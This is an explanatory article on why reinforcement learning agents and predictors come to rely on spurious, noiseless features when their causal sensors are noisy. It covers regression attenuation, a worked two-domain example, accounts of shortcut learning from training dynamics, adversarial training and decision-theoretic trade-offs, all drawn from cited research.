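# Spurious correlations and shortcut features in reinforcement learning under observation noise

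## Noisy sensors, causal variables and spurious features: the basic set-up

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. During training, it learns which measurements of its surroundings go along with reward. Some of these links, called spurious correlations, hold only under the training conditions. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a self-driving car that trains in sunny California and learns to treat a blue sky as a sign that it is safe to accelerate. In overcast Seattle the cue is gone, although the road and the physics of the car work as before.

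An agent may observe a variable that affects its reward only through a noisy sensor, while another observed feature tracks that variable without error, but in a way that differs between environments. Using the error-free feature raises reward in training but can make the agent fail in other environments.

### Agents, states and rewards

A cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to its top is a small, standard test problem in control. In the version that *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) describes, the program has to keep the pole from tipping over by pushing the cart horizontally. The DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated tasks that *dm_control* (2020) documents, uses the same cart and pole in a balance task, where the pole starts near upright, and a swing-up task, where it starts pointing down.

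The program is the *agent*, and the cart, pole and track are its *environment*. The *state* is the set of facts about the environment that, together with the agent's action, determines what can happen next and how likely it is. Here the state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At every step the agent receives an *observation*, chooses an *action* (here the force) and gets a *reward*, which is a single number. Suppose the reward is high when the pole is upright and the cart is near the middle of the track. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may assign probabilities to several actions.

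Since an action now can pay off much later, the agent's target is the *return*, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows that policy. Many algorithms estimate values and use the estimates to improve the policy, and some also train a separate predictor of reward. A misleading feature can affect the value estimates, the policy or the reward predictor.

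A *causal state variable* is a part of the state that affects reward, either directly or through later states. In this example, the cart's position affects reward directly, while its velocity affects reward through the cart's position a moment later.

So far we could assume that the agent sees the state itself, as in the standard Markov decision process (MDP). Often the agent sees less, which is called *partial observability*. Murphy writes the observation as a function of the hidden state and a random error, and distinguishes two ways it can fail to reveal the state. It may be partial, as when an agent in a maze sees only the door in front of it and many locations have the same view. It may also be noisy, as when a sensor reads 0.60 metres but the cart could be at 0.55 or 0.68. *Observation noise* is this random error between the true value and the reading.

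Under partial observability, an ideal agent keeps a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the possible states given everything it has seen and done, and updates it by Bayes' rule at each step. The belief state contains all that an optimal policy needs from the past. Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable" in general, so practical agents use approximations, such as acting on the last few observations or on a learned memory. Such agents cannot average away all their sensor noise, so any cleaner source of the same information is useful to them.

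### Causes, interventions and domains

The cart now has two instruments. One is a position sensor with a random error of several centimetres, and the other is a wall display that shows the cart's position without error. Three sites have the same cart and sensor, but the display uses metres at the first site, half-metres at the second and thirds of a metre at the third. No display is labelled with its unit. When the cart is 0.6 metres to the right of centre, the displays show 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8, while the sensor reads about 0.6 at every site.

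A *causal graph* records what depends on what. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the cart, arrows run from position to the sensor reading, from position to the display, and from position to reward. A further arrow runs from the site's unit to the display, and one from the random error to the sensor reading. Equations can fill in the amounts:

- sensor reading = position + random error
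- display = unit factor × position
- reward = some function of position, pole angle and force

Such equations are causal, and more than a summary of data, because they can be used to predict the effects of *interventions*. An intervention sets a variable, or changes how it is determined, independently of its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match sets the flame independently of both. In the model, a new equation that simply states the flame's level replaces the old one, "breaking the arrows" into the flame. The meat then cooks according to the new flame, but the gas level stays the same, because effects travel only in the direction of the arrows.

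The same exercise shows that the cart's position is the causal variable, and that the sensor reading and the display are both effects of it. If somebody pushes the cart to a new position, the sensor reading, the display and the reward all change. If somebody overwrites the number on the display or falsifies the sensor reading, neither the cart's position nor the reward changes unless the agent acts on the false value. The difference between the trustworthy instrument and the untrustworthy one therefore cannot be that one of them causes the reward.

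Partial observability also differs from confounding. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues define a hidden confounder as an unobserved variable that influences both the action and its outcome. In their example, a doctor gives aggressive treatment to the patients who look worst, so aggressive treatment is associated with bad results in the records even if it helps. The cart problem has no hidden confounder as long as the agent chooses its own forces from what it observes, and the difficulty there is which features the agent uses.

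The three sites are *domains*, meaning versions of one environment that share the task but may differ in how observations relate to the state. The term comes from work on prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020) defines a domain as one probability distribution over inputs and targets, and uses the same measure of error in every domain. The *risk* of a predictor in a domain is its expected loss there. *Pooled training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), combines the examples from all training domains and minimises the average loss. A closely related idea in reinforcement learning is the contextual MDP, which Murphy describes as an MDP whose dynamics and rewards depend on a hidden parameter that stays constant. His example is a video game that generates a new level for each episode. In the cart problem, the hidden parameter is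 the display's unit, which affects only the observation.

Krueger and colleagues count any change to the mechanism that produces a variable as an intervention. Under this definition, moving the agent from one site to another is an intervention on the display, because it gives the display's equation a new factor and leaves every other equation unchanged.

### The observation (s + ε, ηs′)

The cart with its two instruments is an instance of a general form, which Krueger and colleagues used to plant spurious features in simulated control tasks:

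o = (s + ε, ηs′)

- o is the observation, everything the agent receives at one step.
- s is the true state, a list of numbers.
- ε (epsilon) is the observation noise, a fresh random error at each step.
- s′ is a copy of one or two of the numbers in s, taken before the noise enters. In much of the literature a prime marks the *next* state; here it does not.
- η (eta) is the *scale factor*, a number that is constant within a domain and differs between domains.

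The first part, s + ε, is the noisy sensor, and the second, ηs′, is the *noiseless copy*. In the original version, η is 1 and 2 in the two training domains and 3 in the test domain, the same factors as in the three wall displays.

Within any one domain, the noiseless copy is more accurate than the sensor, because dividing it by η recovers the true value exactly, whereas the sensor always leaves some doubt. But the agent does not receive η. A display reading of 0.6 means 0.6 metres at the first site, 0.3 at the second and 0.2 at the third, so a policy that has learned one conversion will misjudge the position under another. Since reward depends on position, the relation between the display and reward also changes with η. This makes the copy a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts reward or good actions in training through a relationship that can change elsewhere. The display is still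 perfectly accurate, and its link with position at any given site is as systematic as the sensor's, so "spurious" here does not mean false or accidental.

The sensor reading, by contrast, is the true position plus the same kind of error in every domain. A predictor is *invariant* if the relationship it uses between inputs and target holds in every domain. A predictor that relies on the sensor alone can meet this condition, but noise makes its predictions less accurate. The invariance is exact only if the cart's typical positions and the size of the errors are the same in every domain, because the best estimate of position from a noisy reading also depends on where the cart usually is.

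Another definition of spurious correlation is based on hidden common causes. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that sees heavy traffic by day and light traffic by night. Brightness and traffic do not cause each other. Both depend on the sun and human activity, which the car does not observe. The display and reward fit this pattern, since both depend on a position that the agent never sees directly, but the failures have different sources. On the road, the hidden cause starts to behave differently, for example when a special event fills the streets at night. At the cart's new site, the position may behave exactly as before, but the way it affects the display has changed.

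A *shortcut* is a policy or predictor that relies on a spurious feature when a more stable one was available. The correlations that shortcuts use can come from domains, and also from the agent's own policy, as Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) illustrate in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*.

### Noise, distractors and features that change their meaning

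Papers on robustness in reinforcement learning use "noise" and "spurious" to mean several different things, and results about one may not apply to another.

Random noise on a relevant variable is the ε in the formula. The sensor measures the right quantity with a small error. If the errors are independent, a hundred readings of a stationary cart give a far better estimate than one. According to Ding and colleagues, earlier work on robust reinforcement learning usually guards against unstructured disturbances like this, or against small perturbations, by preparing for anything within a certain distance of the training conditions. A change of units fits neither description well, because it is large and multiplies every display reading by the same factor.

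Irrelevant distractors are features that vary but do not affect the task. *RePo* (2023) gives the example of a television playing within the camera's view. Formally, one can split the state into a relevant part and an irrelevant part, where neither the reward nor the movement of the relevant part depends on the irrelevant part. An agent can therefore ignore the television without losing anything. Lighting is less clear-cut, and *RePo* notes that the state can affect visual features such as shadows even when those features do not affect the state. For example, a shadow of the cart on the wall carries information about the cart's position. If an agent steers by the shadow, the shadow is no longer just a distractor, because its relation to the cart's position changes when somebody moves the lamp.

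*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) also considers variables that behave differently across environments without affecting expected reward. Its main analysis assumes that two different underlying states never produce the same observation. This assumption suits a camera that captures everything relevant along with many irrelevant details. Observation noise violates it, because two different cart positions can produce the same sensor reading.

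The noiseless copy is the same kind of feature as the shadow. In training it is more informative than the proper sensor, so an agent that discards it loses precision. The conflict between accuracy at the training site and stability at other sites arises only in this case. Distractors do not create it, because ignoring them loses no accuracy, and neither does noise alone, because its characteristics need not change between sites.

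### How to test for reliance on a feature

The fact that a feature correlates with reward does not establish that a policy uses it. The test is an intervention. The experimenter trains the agent, freezes the policy, changes the feature or its correlation with the state, leaves everything else alone, and measures how much reward is lost:

loss = expected return with the feature as in training − expected return with the feature changed

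The two main ways to change the feature are to alter the correlation while keeping the feature informative, as a new value of η does, and to destroy the information. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues destroy it in a cart-pole task, where they add eight spurious features to the four real ones. The added features encode the best action during training and become pure noise at test.

Rescaling the wall display and replacing it with random numbers can lead to different conclusions about the same policy. Suppose a policy uses the display only to tell which side of the centre the cart is on. Multiplying the display by a positive number leaves the side unchanged, so changing the unit does not affect the policy, but random numbers would hurt its performance badly. A test with a new η therefore measures only vulnerability to a change of scale, while a test with pure noise measures any dependence on the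 display.

A fall in reward also needs a comparison. The new domain may be harder, or tripling the displayed value may give a neural network larger inputs than any in its training data and disrupt its output in ways that have little to do with a learned shortcut. Testing an agent that never received the feature under the same two conditions helps distinguish the effect of a harder domain from reliance on the feature.

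Reward also may not reveal a shortcut. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study language models trained with reinforcement learning to decide when to call tools such as web search. A model may run a needless search because of an irrelevant tag in the question, ignore the results, and still answer correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore ask the model each question with and without the tag and compare how often it calls the tool. The equivalent test for the cart is to change the display while holding the state and sensor reading fixed, and record whether the force changes.

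## Statistical theory: why noise shifts weight to a noiseless feature

Many agents learn to predict reward, or the value of a state, by regression. They adjust the weights on their inputs to minimize the squared error of their predictions. In linear regression, the simplest case, one can calculate the best weights exactly and show that when an input becomes noisy, it loses weight and other inputs that track the same quantity gain weight.

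### Attenuation

Suppose a regression has to estimate the cart's true position s from the sensor reading s + ε alone, and write σ² for the variance of the error ε. The best weight on the reading is its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. Independent errors leave the covariance at Var(s) but add σ² to the variance of the reading, so the weight is

Var(s) / (Var(s) + σ²)

Without noise this is 1. If the errors vary as much as the positions do, it is 1/2, and a reading of 2 metres from the centre gives an estimate of 1 metre. Although the sensor is right on average, the cart is usually closer to the centre than an extreme reading suggests, because extreme readings tend to occur when the error points outwards.

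Epidemiologists encounter the same formula when they relate an illness to an exposure they can only measure with error. According to *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide to correcting for such errors, the slope for the noisy measurement equals the slope for the true exposure times this ratio. Statisticians call the shrinkage attenuation or regression dilution, and *Regression dilution bias*, another paper on correction methods, calls the ratio the "reliability ratio". The shrunken slope is wrong for epidemiologists, who want to know how much the outcome would change if the exposure changed, but it is the best available slope for a predictor that only ever receives noisy readings.

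Random errors in the target, by contrast, make the slope harder to estimate from a small sample, but with enough data the estimate still approaches the true slope.

### Why a noisy reading leaves other clues useful

If an agent knows the true position s exactly, the display adds no information about the target, because s *screens off* the display from the target. A noisy reading of s doesn't screen it off, because some uncertainty about the position remains. If positions and errors are normally distributed with variances 1 and σ², the remaining variance is σ²/(1 + σ²), and any other feature that correlates with s can help reduce it.

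*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on 120 summer days. Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, and the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's subjective ratings of the heat, which have a reliability ratio of 0.4, leaves a correlation of 0.33. This false link appeared in 92% of 10,000 simulation runs.

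More data does not help, because a bigger sample only measures the leftover correlation more precisely. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate how often a standard test, meant to have a 5% false-positive rate, wrongly indicates that a variable makes a contribution of its own. With 30,000 observations, modest correlations of 0.2 and a respectable reliability of 0.8, the rate is 25%, and at a reliability of 0.4 it is 76%. The leftover correlation is real, in that someone who has only the heat ratings would predict deaths better by also looking at ice cream sales, but it is a mistake to read it as an effect of ice cream.

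Screening off weakens gradually as measurement error increases. In a linear example from *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017), two variables are related only through a third. As the error in the third variable grows, the correlation that remains after controlling for it rises from zero towards the full correlation between the other two. A recent review, *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, lists as a misperception the belief that error in a control variable can only weaken associations, not create them.

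Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, work out what this does to a predictor. In their model a hidden quantity z fully determines the target, and the predictor sees a noisy version of z together with a noise-free label for the group a person belongs to. The label has no effect on the target. It does correlate with z, because the groups have different averages. For one hidden quantity with variance V inside each group, and a target equal to z, the best weights are

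- on the noisy reading: V / (V + σ²)
- on the group label: σ² / (V + σ²) × the difference between the group averages

The weight on the label is therefore zero without noise and grows as the noise increases, even with infinite data. For example, if the two groups have averages of 1 and 4, V = 2/3 and σ² = 1, the weight on the reading is 8/11 (about 0.73) without the label. With the label, that weight falls to 0.4, and two people with the same z but in different groups get predictions 1.8 apart, with the higher prediction going to the person in the higher group.

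Khani and Liang tested the pattern on data about crime rates in US communities, the grades of secondary school students and the grades of law students. When they added noise to the other features, the weight on group membership rose in the datasets where the groups had different averages. They also found that once the groups become alike, a predictor that never used group membership adapts immediately, while one that did improves gradually, with roughly 1/K of the original disparity left after K batches of new data for each batch of old data.

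### A worked example with two training domains

The noiseless copy is a more useful clue than a group label because it tracks s itself. Its only limitation in training is that its scale differs between domains, and a short calculation shows that this matters little.

Let the target be s, with mean 0 and variance 1. The inputs are the sensor reading s + ε and the copy ηs, and the predictor is

a(s + ε) + bηs

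where a and b are the weights to find. The prediction misses s by (1 − a − bη)s − aε, so the risk in a domain with scale factor η is

R(η) = (1 − a − bη)² + a²σ²

The first term is the error from getting the scale wrong, and the second is the sensor noise that enters through the weight a. The training domains have η = 1 and η = 2, and pooled training minimises the average of R(1) and R(2).

For a given a, the copy has to supply the remaining 1 − a of the signal. In the first domain that takes b = 1 − a, and in the second b = (1 − a)/2. The best compromise is b = 0.6(1 − a), which leaves an average scale error of 0.1(1 − a)². It remains to minimise

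0.1(1 − a)² + σ²a²

and the solution is

a = 0.1 / (0.1 + σ²) = 1 / (1 + 10σ²)

The value 0.1 acts like a noise variance for the copy and measures how badly a single conversion factor fits both domains. The sensor gets most of the weight only when its noise variance is below 0.1, a tenth of the position's variance.

| Noise variance σ² | Weight a on sensor | Weight b on copy | Average training risk | Risk at η = 3 | Risk of best sensor-only predictor, any η |
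|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

Without noise, pooled training on two domains is enough to learn the causal predictor, because no single display weight b fits both. At σ² = 1 the exact weights are a = 1/11 on the sensor and b = 6/11 on the display, so the predictor relies almost entirely on the display. Its average training risk is 0.09, compared with 0.50 for the best predictor that uses only the sensor. In a new domain with η = 3, its risk rises to 0.54, while the sensor-only predictor's risk is still 0.50.

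That is a small loss for a large gain, and the last row of the table is stranger still. Once σ² exceeds 1.25, the shortcut beats the sensor even at η = 3, because a misread display is then still better than a very poor sensor. The relative damage at η = 3 is greatest when the sensor is fairly good: at σ² = 0.1 the shortcut doubles the risk. But η = 3 is also a mild shift. With σ² = 1 and η = 5, the risk is 3.3, more than three times that of ignoring both instruments and always guessing the centre of the track. Nothing in the training data says which of these domains will come next. (A predictor that remembers earlier observations could estimate η and adjust, and an invariance penalty would change the weights, but pooled training on single observations has neither.)

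Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, found the same trade-off between accuracy and stability in a practical prediction problem. Their models predict how likely one search algorithm is to beat another at finding the lowest point of a function. The algorithms only compare the function's values, so stretching those values without changing their order does not affect which algorithm wins, but it changes many of the features the models use. A model with all features explained 85% of the variance on ordinary test problems and 23% on stretched ones, whereas a model with only the unaffected features explained 45% on both.

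Tanaka and colleagues call a feature spurious if it carries information about the target in training that the core feature lacks, and carries none at deployment. At a single site, the display meets the first condition only when the sensor is noisy, because it would add nothing to a perfect sensor's reading. The display does not quite meet the second condition, because it is still informative at a new site to anyone who can work out the unit.

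### Noise between the feature and the target

Statistical papers on shortcuts often model noise as a disturbance, which is part of what happens in the world, rather than as measurement error, which is the kind of noise a sensor has. *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) explains the difference with exercise, burned calories and weight loss. If a device misreads the calories, that is measurement error and the person's weight is unaffected, but if some unmodelled cause makes the person burn more calories, that is a disturbance and the weight changes too.

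Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse disturbances. In their model the predictor sees the core feature, meaning the one with a stable relation to the target, without any error. The target is the core signal plus a random disturbance with variance v_core, and the spurious feature is the target plus further noise with variance v_spu. (Their own symbol for these noise levels is η, which here stands for the scale factor.) Their Lemma 1 gives the share of the weight that goes to the core feature when training loss is lowest:

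v_spu / (v_core + v_spu)

This has the same form as 0.1/(0.1 + σ²) in the worked example. In both cases, the weight on each source of information depends on how noisy the other one is, but for different reasons. In the model of Ye and colleagues, the spurious feature is an effect of the target, so it carries information about the part of the target that the core feature cannot predict. Measuring the core feature better would not make it redundant. In the sensor problem, the position determines the target completely, so a better sensor would solve the problem. Attenuation occurs only in the sensor problem. In the model of Ye and colleagues, a predictor restricted to the core feature gives that feature full weight, however large the disturbance.

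Ye and colleagues' two main theorems concern a popular fix, which is to train a network on data with the spurious correlation and then refit only its last layer on a small sample from the new environment. This is meant to work because the network may have learned the core feature anyway and only need to reweight it. For a two-layer linear network with unlimited data, they prove that when v_core is smaller than v_spu, the error after refitting is at most (1 + v_core/v_spu) times the best possible, plus a term that vanishes as training continues (Theorem 1). When v_core is larger, the error stays above the best possible by a factor that can grow with v_core/v_spu (Theorem 2). A network that has learned mostly the spurious feature must scale up its output to recover the core signal, which also scales up the spurious part that is no longer useful.

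The image experiments varied the noise by flipping labels. The Dominoes dataset shows a photograph above a handwritten digit, where the photograph is the core feature and the digit is the spurious one. Training before the refit improved accuracy by 6.7% when the photograph was less noisy than the digit. As the photograph became noisier relative to the digit, the gain turned into a loss of up to 12%. On Waterbirds, where the background correlates with the type of bird, training became harmful at about the predicted point, when 6% of labels were wrong for the core feature and 5% for the background. On CelebA, which pairs hair colour with gender, training still helped slightly when the rates were 10% for the core feature and 6% for the spurious one, so comparing noise levels only roughly predicts when training becomes harmful.

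Variation in the core feature can have a similar effect. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of images of cows on grass, where the cows vary a lot in appearance and the grass hardly varies. It uses an earlier theorem by Sagawa and colleagues to show that a linear classifier with more input dimensions than training images relies mostly on the grass. In the paper's model, training on image-caption pairs reduces this reliance because it weights features by how strongly they vary together in image and text. The benefit disappears if the captions contain only the class label.

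Wrong labels can also do harm when a model memorises them. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually also more accurate on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region correlated with the label. When half of the labels were subject to noise and the networks fitted every label, the networks that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on shifted data. Networks that stopped short of a perfect fit kept the usual relationship, though it was weaker. To fit a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant details that single out that example, and those details change in the new domain. In the paper's linear simulations, more data made performance under shift worse because it added more wrong labels to memorise. Sensor noise can cause a shortcut without memorisation,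 as in the worked example, where the predictor fits no particular data point.

### Shortcuts without noise

In the explanation so far, the shortcut is the solution that minimises training loss. A rival explanation is based on how networks learn. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and some features reduce it faster than others.

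The worked example shows this too when σ² = 0, where the best weights are a = 1 and b = 0. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent first raises them together, since both inputs grow with s. It then raises a while lowering b, which is about 47 times slower. Between these two phases, the weights are near a = 0.28 and b = 0.45, and the training loss has already fallen by 95%. Stopping there gives almost the same weights as fully training a predictor with σ² = 0.26 (a = 0.28 and b = 0.43), so the weights alone are not enough to tell whether noise or early stopping produced them.

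*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. A feature can be more available because it has a larger numerical scale or covers more pixels, for instance. In the paper's generated data, a core feature gave the right label 90% of the time, while a more available shortcut was equally predictive or, often, less so. Deep networks could prefer the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In images where the core feature was a square's colour and the shortcut was a circle's colour, a standard vision network favoured the circle if it was big enough. The preference for the shortcut grew with network depth. Linear models showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

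However, a linear model can still rely on a shortcut that adds no information. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider tasks in which the stable feature determines the label perfectly. Their linear model has 300 inputs: a stable feature equal to the label, a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time and is ten times larger, and 298 inputs of pure noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

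Many sets of weights fit such data perfectly. Gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, moves towards the set with the smallest weights overall that still classifies every example correctly by a given margin. Because the shortcut is large, a small weight on it covers the 90% of examples where it is right. The model gets the remaining 10% right by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that this combination needs smaller weights than relying on the stable feature if the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. They also propose loss functions that push all examples towards the same margin, and these reduced shortcut learning in several image and language tasks.

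Hermann's linear models probably behaved differently because of their data. No feature in that data separated the classes perfectly, and there were no spare noise inputs to memorise, so the loss had a single best solution that a linear model could reach.

The most detailed account of the learning process is from LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. XOR, or exclusive or, is a rule that depends on whether two yes-or-no inputs differ. Neither input says anything about the label without the other, so a network has to learn the combination. LaBonte and Muthukumar added a third input that agrees with the label in a fraction 1 − λ of cases, and left the labels free of noise. A perfect predictor would ignore the third input. They proved what a network with one hidden layer does instead:

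1. In a very short first phase, the weights on the shortcut line up so that each unit pushes the prediction in the shortcut's direction.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, but from a much smaller start.
3. Once the network classifies the majority of examples confidently, these produce almost no error signal. Learning slows down, and the growth of the XOR weights is suppressed for the rest of the training period.

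At the end of that period, the network is right on almost all examples where the shortcut holds and wrong on almost all examples where the shortcut fails, even though it has seen enough data to learn XOR if the shortcut had been absent. The proof requires an extreme correlation, with λ shrinking towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with a constant and large enough λ, the XOR signal eventually overtook the shortcut. The network then split into two groups of units, one for each feature, and never fully dropped the shortcut.

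### Telling the two causes apart

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the network is slow to find the best predictor, a different loss function or more balanced data may be enough. If the best predictor for the training domains uses the copy, a better optimiser will only find the shortcut more reliably.

Hermann and colleagues define *shortcut bias* as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus the reliance of a statistically optimal classifier on the same data. In the worked example, the optimal weight on the copy at σ² = 1 is 6/11. A trained network whose predictions respond to the copy by that much has no shortcut bias, and only reliance beyond that amount needs to be explained by learning dynamics. Measuring the bias requires knowing the optimal predictor, which is realistic for planted features but rarely possible for camera images.

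Where the optimum is unknown, changing the training set-up can help show why a network relies on the copy. The most direct change is to remove the sensor noise and keep everything else the same. In the two-domain example, reliance caused by noise should then disappear once training is complete, while a preference for available features should persist. Another is to multiply the copy by ten in every domain. This leaves the information unchanged, and the best predictor divides b by ten, so any increase in reliance must come from how the network learns. The second test matters for the observation (s + ε, ηs′) because η = 2 makes the copy both exact and numerically large, and a network may favour it for either reason.

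Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, trained small and large networks on synthetic data. Larger networks relied less on the spurious feature when the true feature predicted the label perfectly but required a complicated decision boundary. When the classes overlapped, so that the true feature could only partly predict the label, larger networks relied more on the spurious feature, especially if few training examples broke the correlation. This would be expected if extra capacity helps a network learn difficult features and also helps it exploit other predictive information when the true feature is insufficient. The study used only simple networks and two-dimensional data, but its test would be easy to repeat on a control task.

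### Adversarial training

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that *adversarial training*, a natural way to prepare a model for unreliable inputs, can increase its reliance on spurious features. At each step of this training, an attacker changes the inputs within a fixed budget to maximise the model's error, and the model learns from the altered inputs.

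They study linear regression in which the target depends only on core features and the spurious features merely correlate with them. Standard training with enough data would ignore the spurious ones. The attacker, however, can add an error equal to the budget times the size of the model's weights, and how one measures that size depends on the kind of attack. Compare a model that puts a weight of 1 on a core feature with one that puts 1/2 on it and 1/2 on a close correlate:

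- If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change (an ℓ2 attack), the relevant size is the Euclidean length of the weights. Splitting reduces it from 1 to 0.71.
- If the budget limits the sum of the changes (ℓ1), the relevant size is the largest single weight, which falls from 1 to 0.5.
- If the budget limits only the largest change to any one input (ℓ∞), the relevant size is the sum of the weights. It stays at 1, and splitting gains nothing.

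In the third case, a spurious feature helps only if it has a larger scale than the core features, because it then needs a smaller weight to carry the same signal. Simulations by Moayeri and colleagues agree with this result. When the spurious correlation broke, models that used all features degraded more than core-only models. Moayeri and colleagues also tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than their conventionally trained counterparts did. The effect was stronger for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞ training.

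Sensor noise imposes a similar penalty. In the worked example it adds a²σ² to the risk, which penalizes only the sensor's weight, whereas an attack that can alter every input penalizes all the weights. At the second site, the display's numbers are twice the size of the cart's true position, so using the display incurs a smaller penalty per unit of signal under all three kinds of attack. Moayeri and colleagues did not study control tasks, but by the same arithmetic, training the cart's controller to withstand small attacks on its whole observation could make it depend more on the display, and a new unit at the next site would still mislead it.

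## Decision theory: when using the noiseless feature is the right choice

In the worked example, pooled training put most of the weight on the display because that gave the lowest average loss at the two training sites. This is the right choice unless the agent may have to work at other sites. How much it then hurts performance depends on which other sites are possible and how much of the past the agent can remember.

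### Belief states

An ideal agent under partial observability acts on its belief state. After each action, the agent works out where the action may have led, then reweights every possible state by how well it explains the new observation:

new belief(s_new) ∝ P(observation | s_new) × Σ P(s_new | s_old, action) × old belief(s_old)

The sum runs over all values of s_old. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* that the result is a *sufficient statistic* of the history, meaning that remembering every past observation would not improve an agent's predictions of future ones.

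This formula does not distinguish causes of reward from their effects, or stable relationships from unstable ones. Suppose the agent knows that η is 1 or 2 with equal probability, that positions have variance 1, and that the sensor's typical error is 0.3 metres. If the display reads 1.2 and the sensor reads 0.7, the cart must be at 1.2 or 0.6 metres. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is at 0.6 is 76%, because the sensor reading is much closer to that position. The unit stays constant, so later readings add evidence about it, and once the agent is sure of the unit it can ignore the sensor. The ideal agent for the two training sites therefore relies on the display even more than the pooled linear predictor did, since that predictor had to use one compromise conversion for both sites.

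This agent fails at a site with η = 3 because its initial belief gave that value a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. It settles on η = 2, the better of two wrong explanations, and so estimates the cart's distance from the centre as 1.5 times the true distance. Its calculations are correct, but the set of domains it started with left out the true one.

### How the set of domains changes the answer

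In the linear example with σ² = 1, the pooled predictor has a risk of 0.09 in training, and the best sensor-only predictor has a risk of 0.50 everywhere. Suppose the agent moves to a site with η = 5 with probability p and otherwise stays at the training sites. The pooled predictor then has the lower expected loss as long as p is below about 13%. The threshold is 92% if the new site has η = 3, and 20% if the display there runs backwards (η = −1).

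Designers often cannot put a number on p. They may prefer the predictor whose worst risk over all possible domains is smallest, and one can calculate this for the same example:

| Possible values of η | Weight on sensor | Weight on copy | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
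| any range that includes 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Even a very cautious designer would give some weight to a display whose unit could be anything from 1 to 10. Worst-case reasoning justifies ignoring the display completely only if the range includes zero, so that the display might stop responding to the cart or run backwards, or if the range has no upper limit.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) restates the general theorem behind the worst-case argument. If the inputs include all direct causes of the target, and new domains can differ by arbitrarily large interventions on the inputs, the predictor that uses the causal coefficients has the smallest worst-case error. Under mild interventions, other predictors can do much better. The theorem also assumes that the predictor receives the causes themselves, whereas the cart's controller receives only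 a noisy effect of one cause.

They then tested how often real shifts are large enough to matter, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted the features by likely causal role. For a diabetes diagnosis, for example, they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models that used only the causes, both in the training domains and in new ones. Adding effects of the target to the causes also improved accuracy in new domains.

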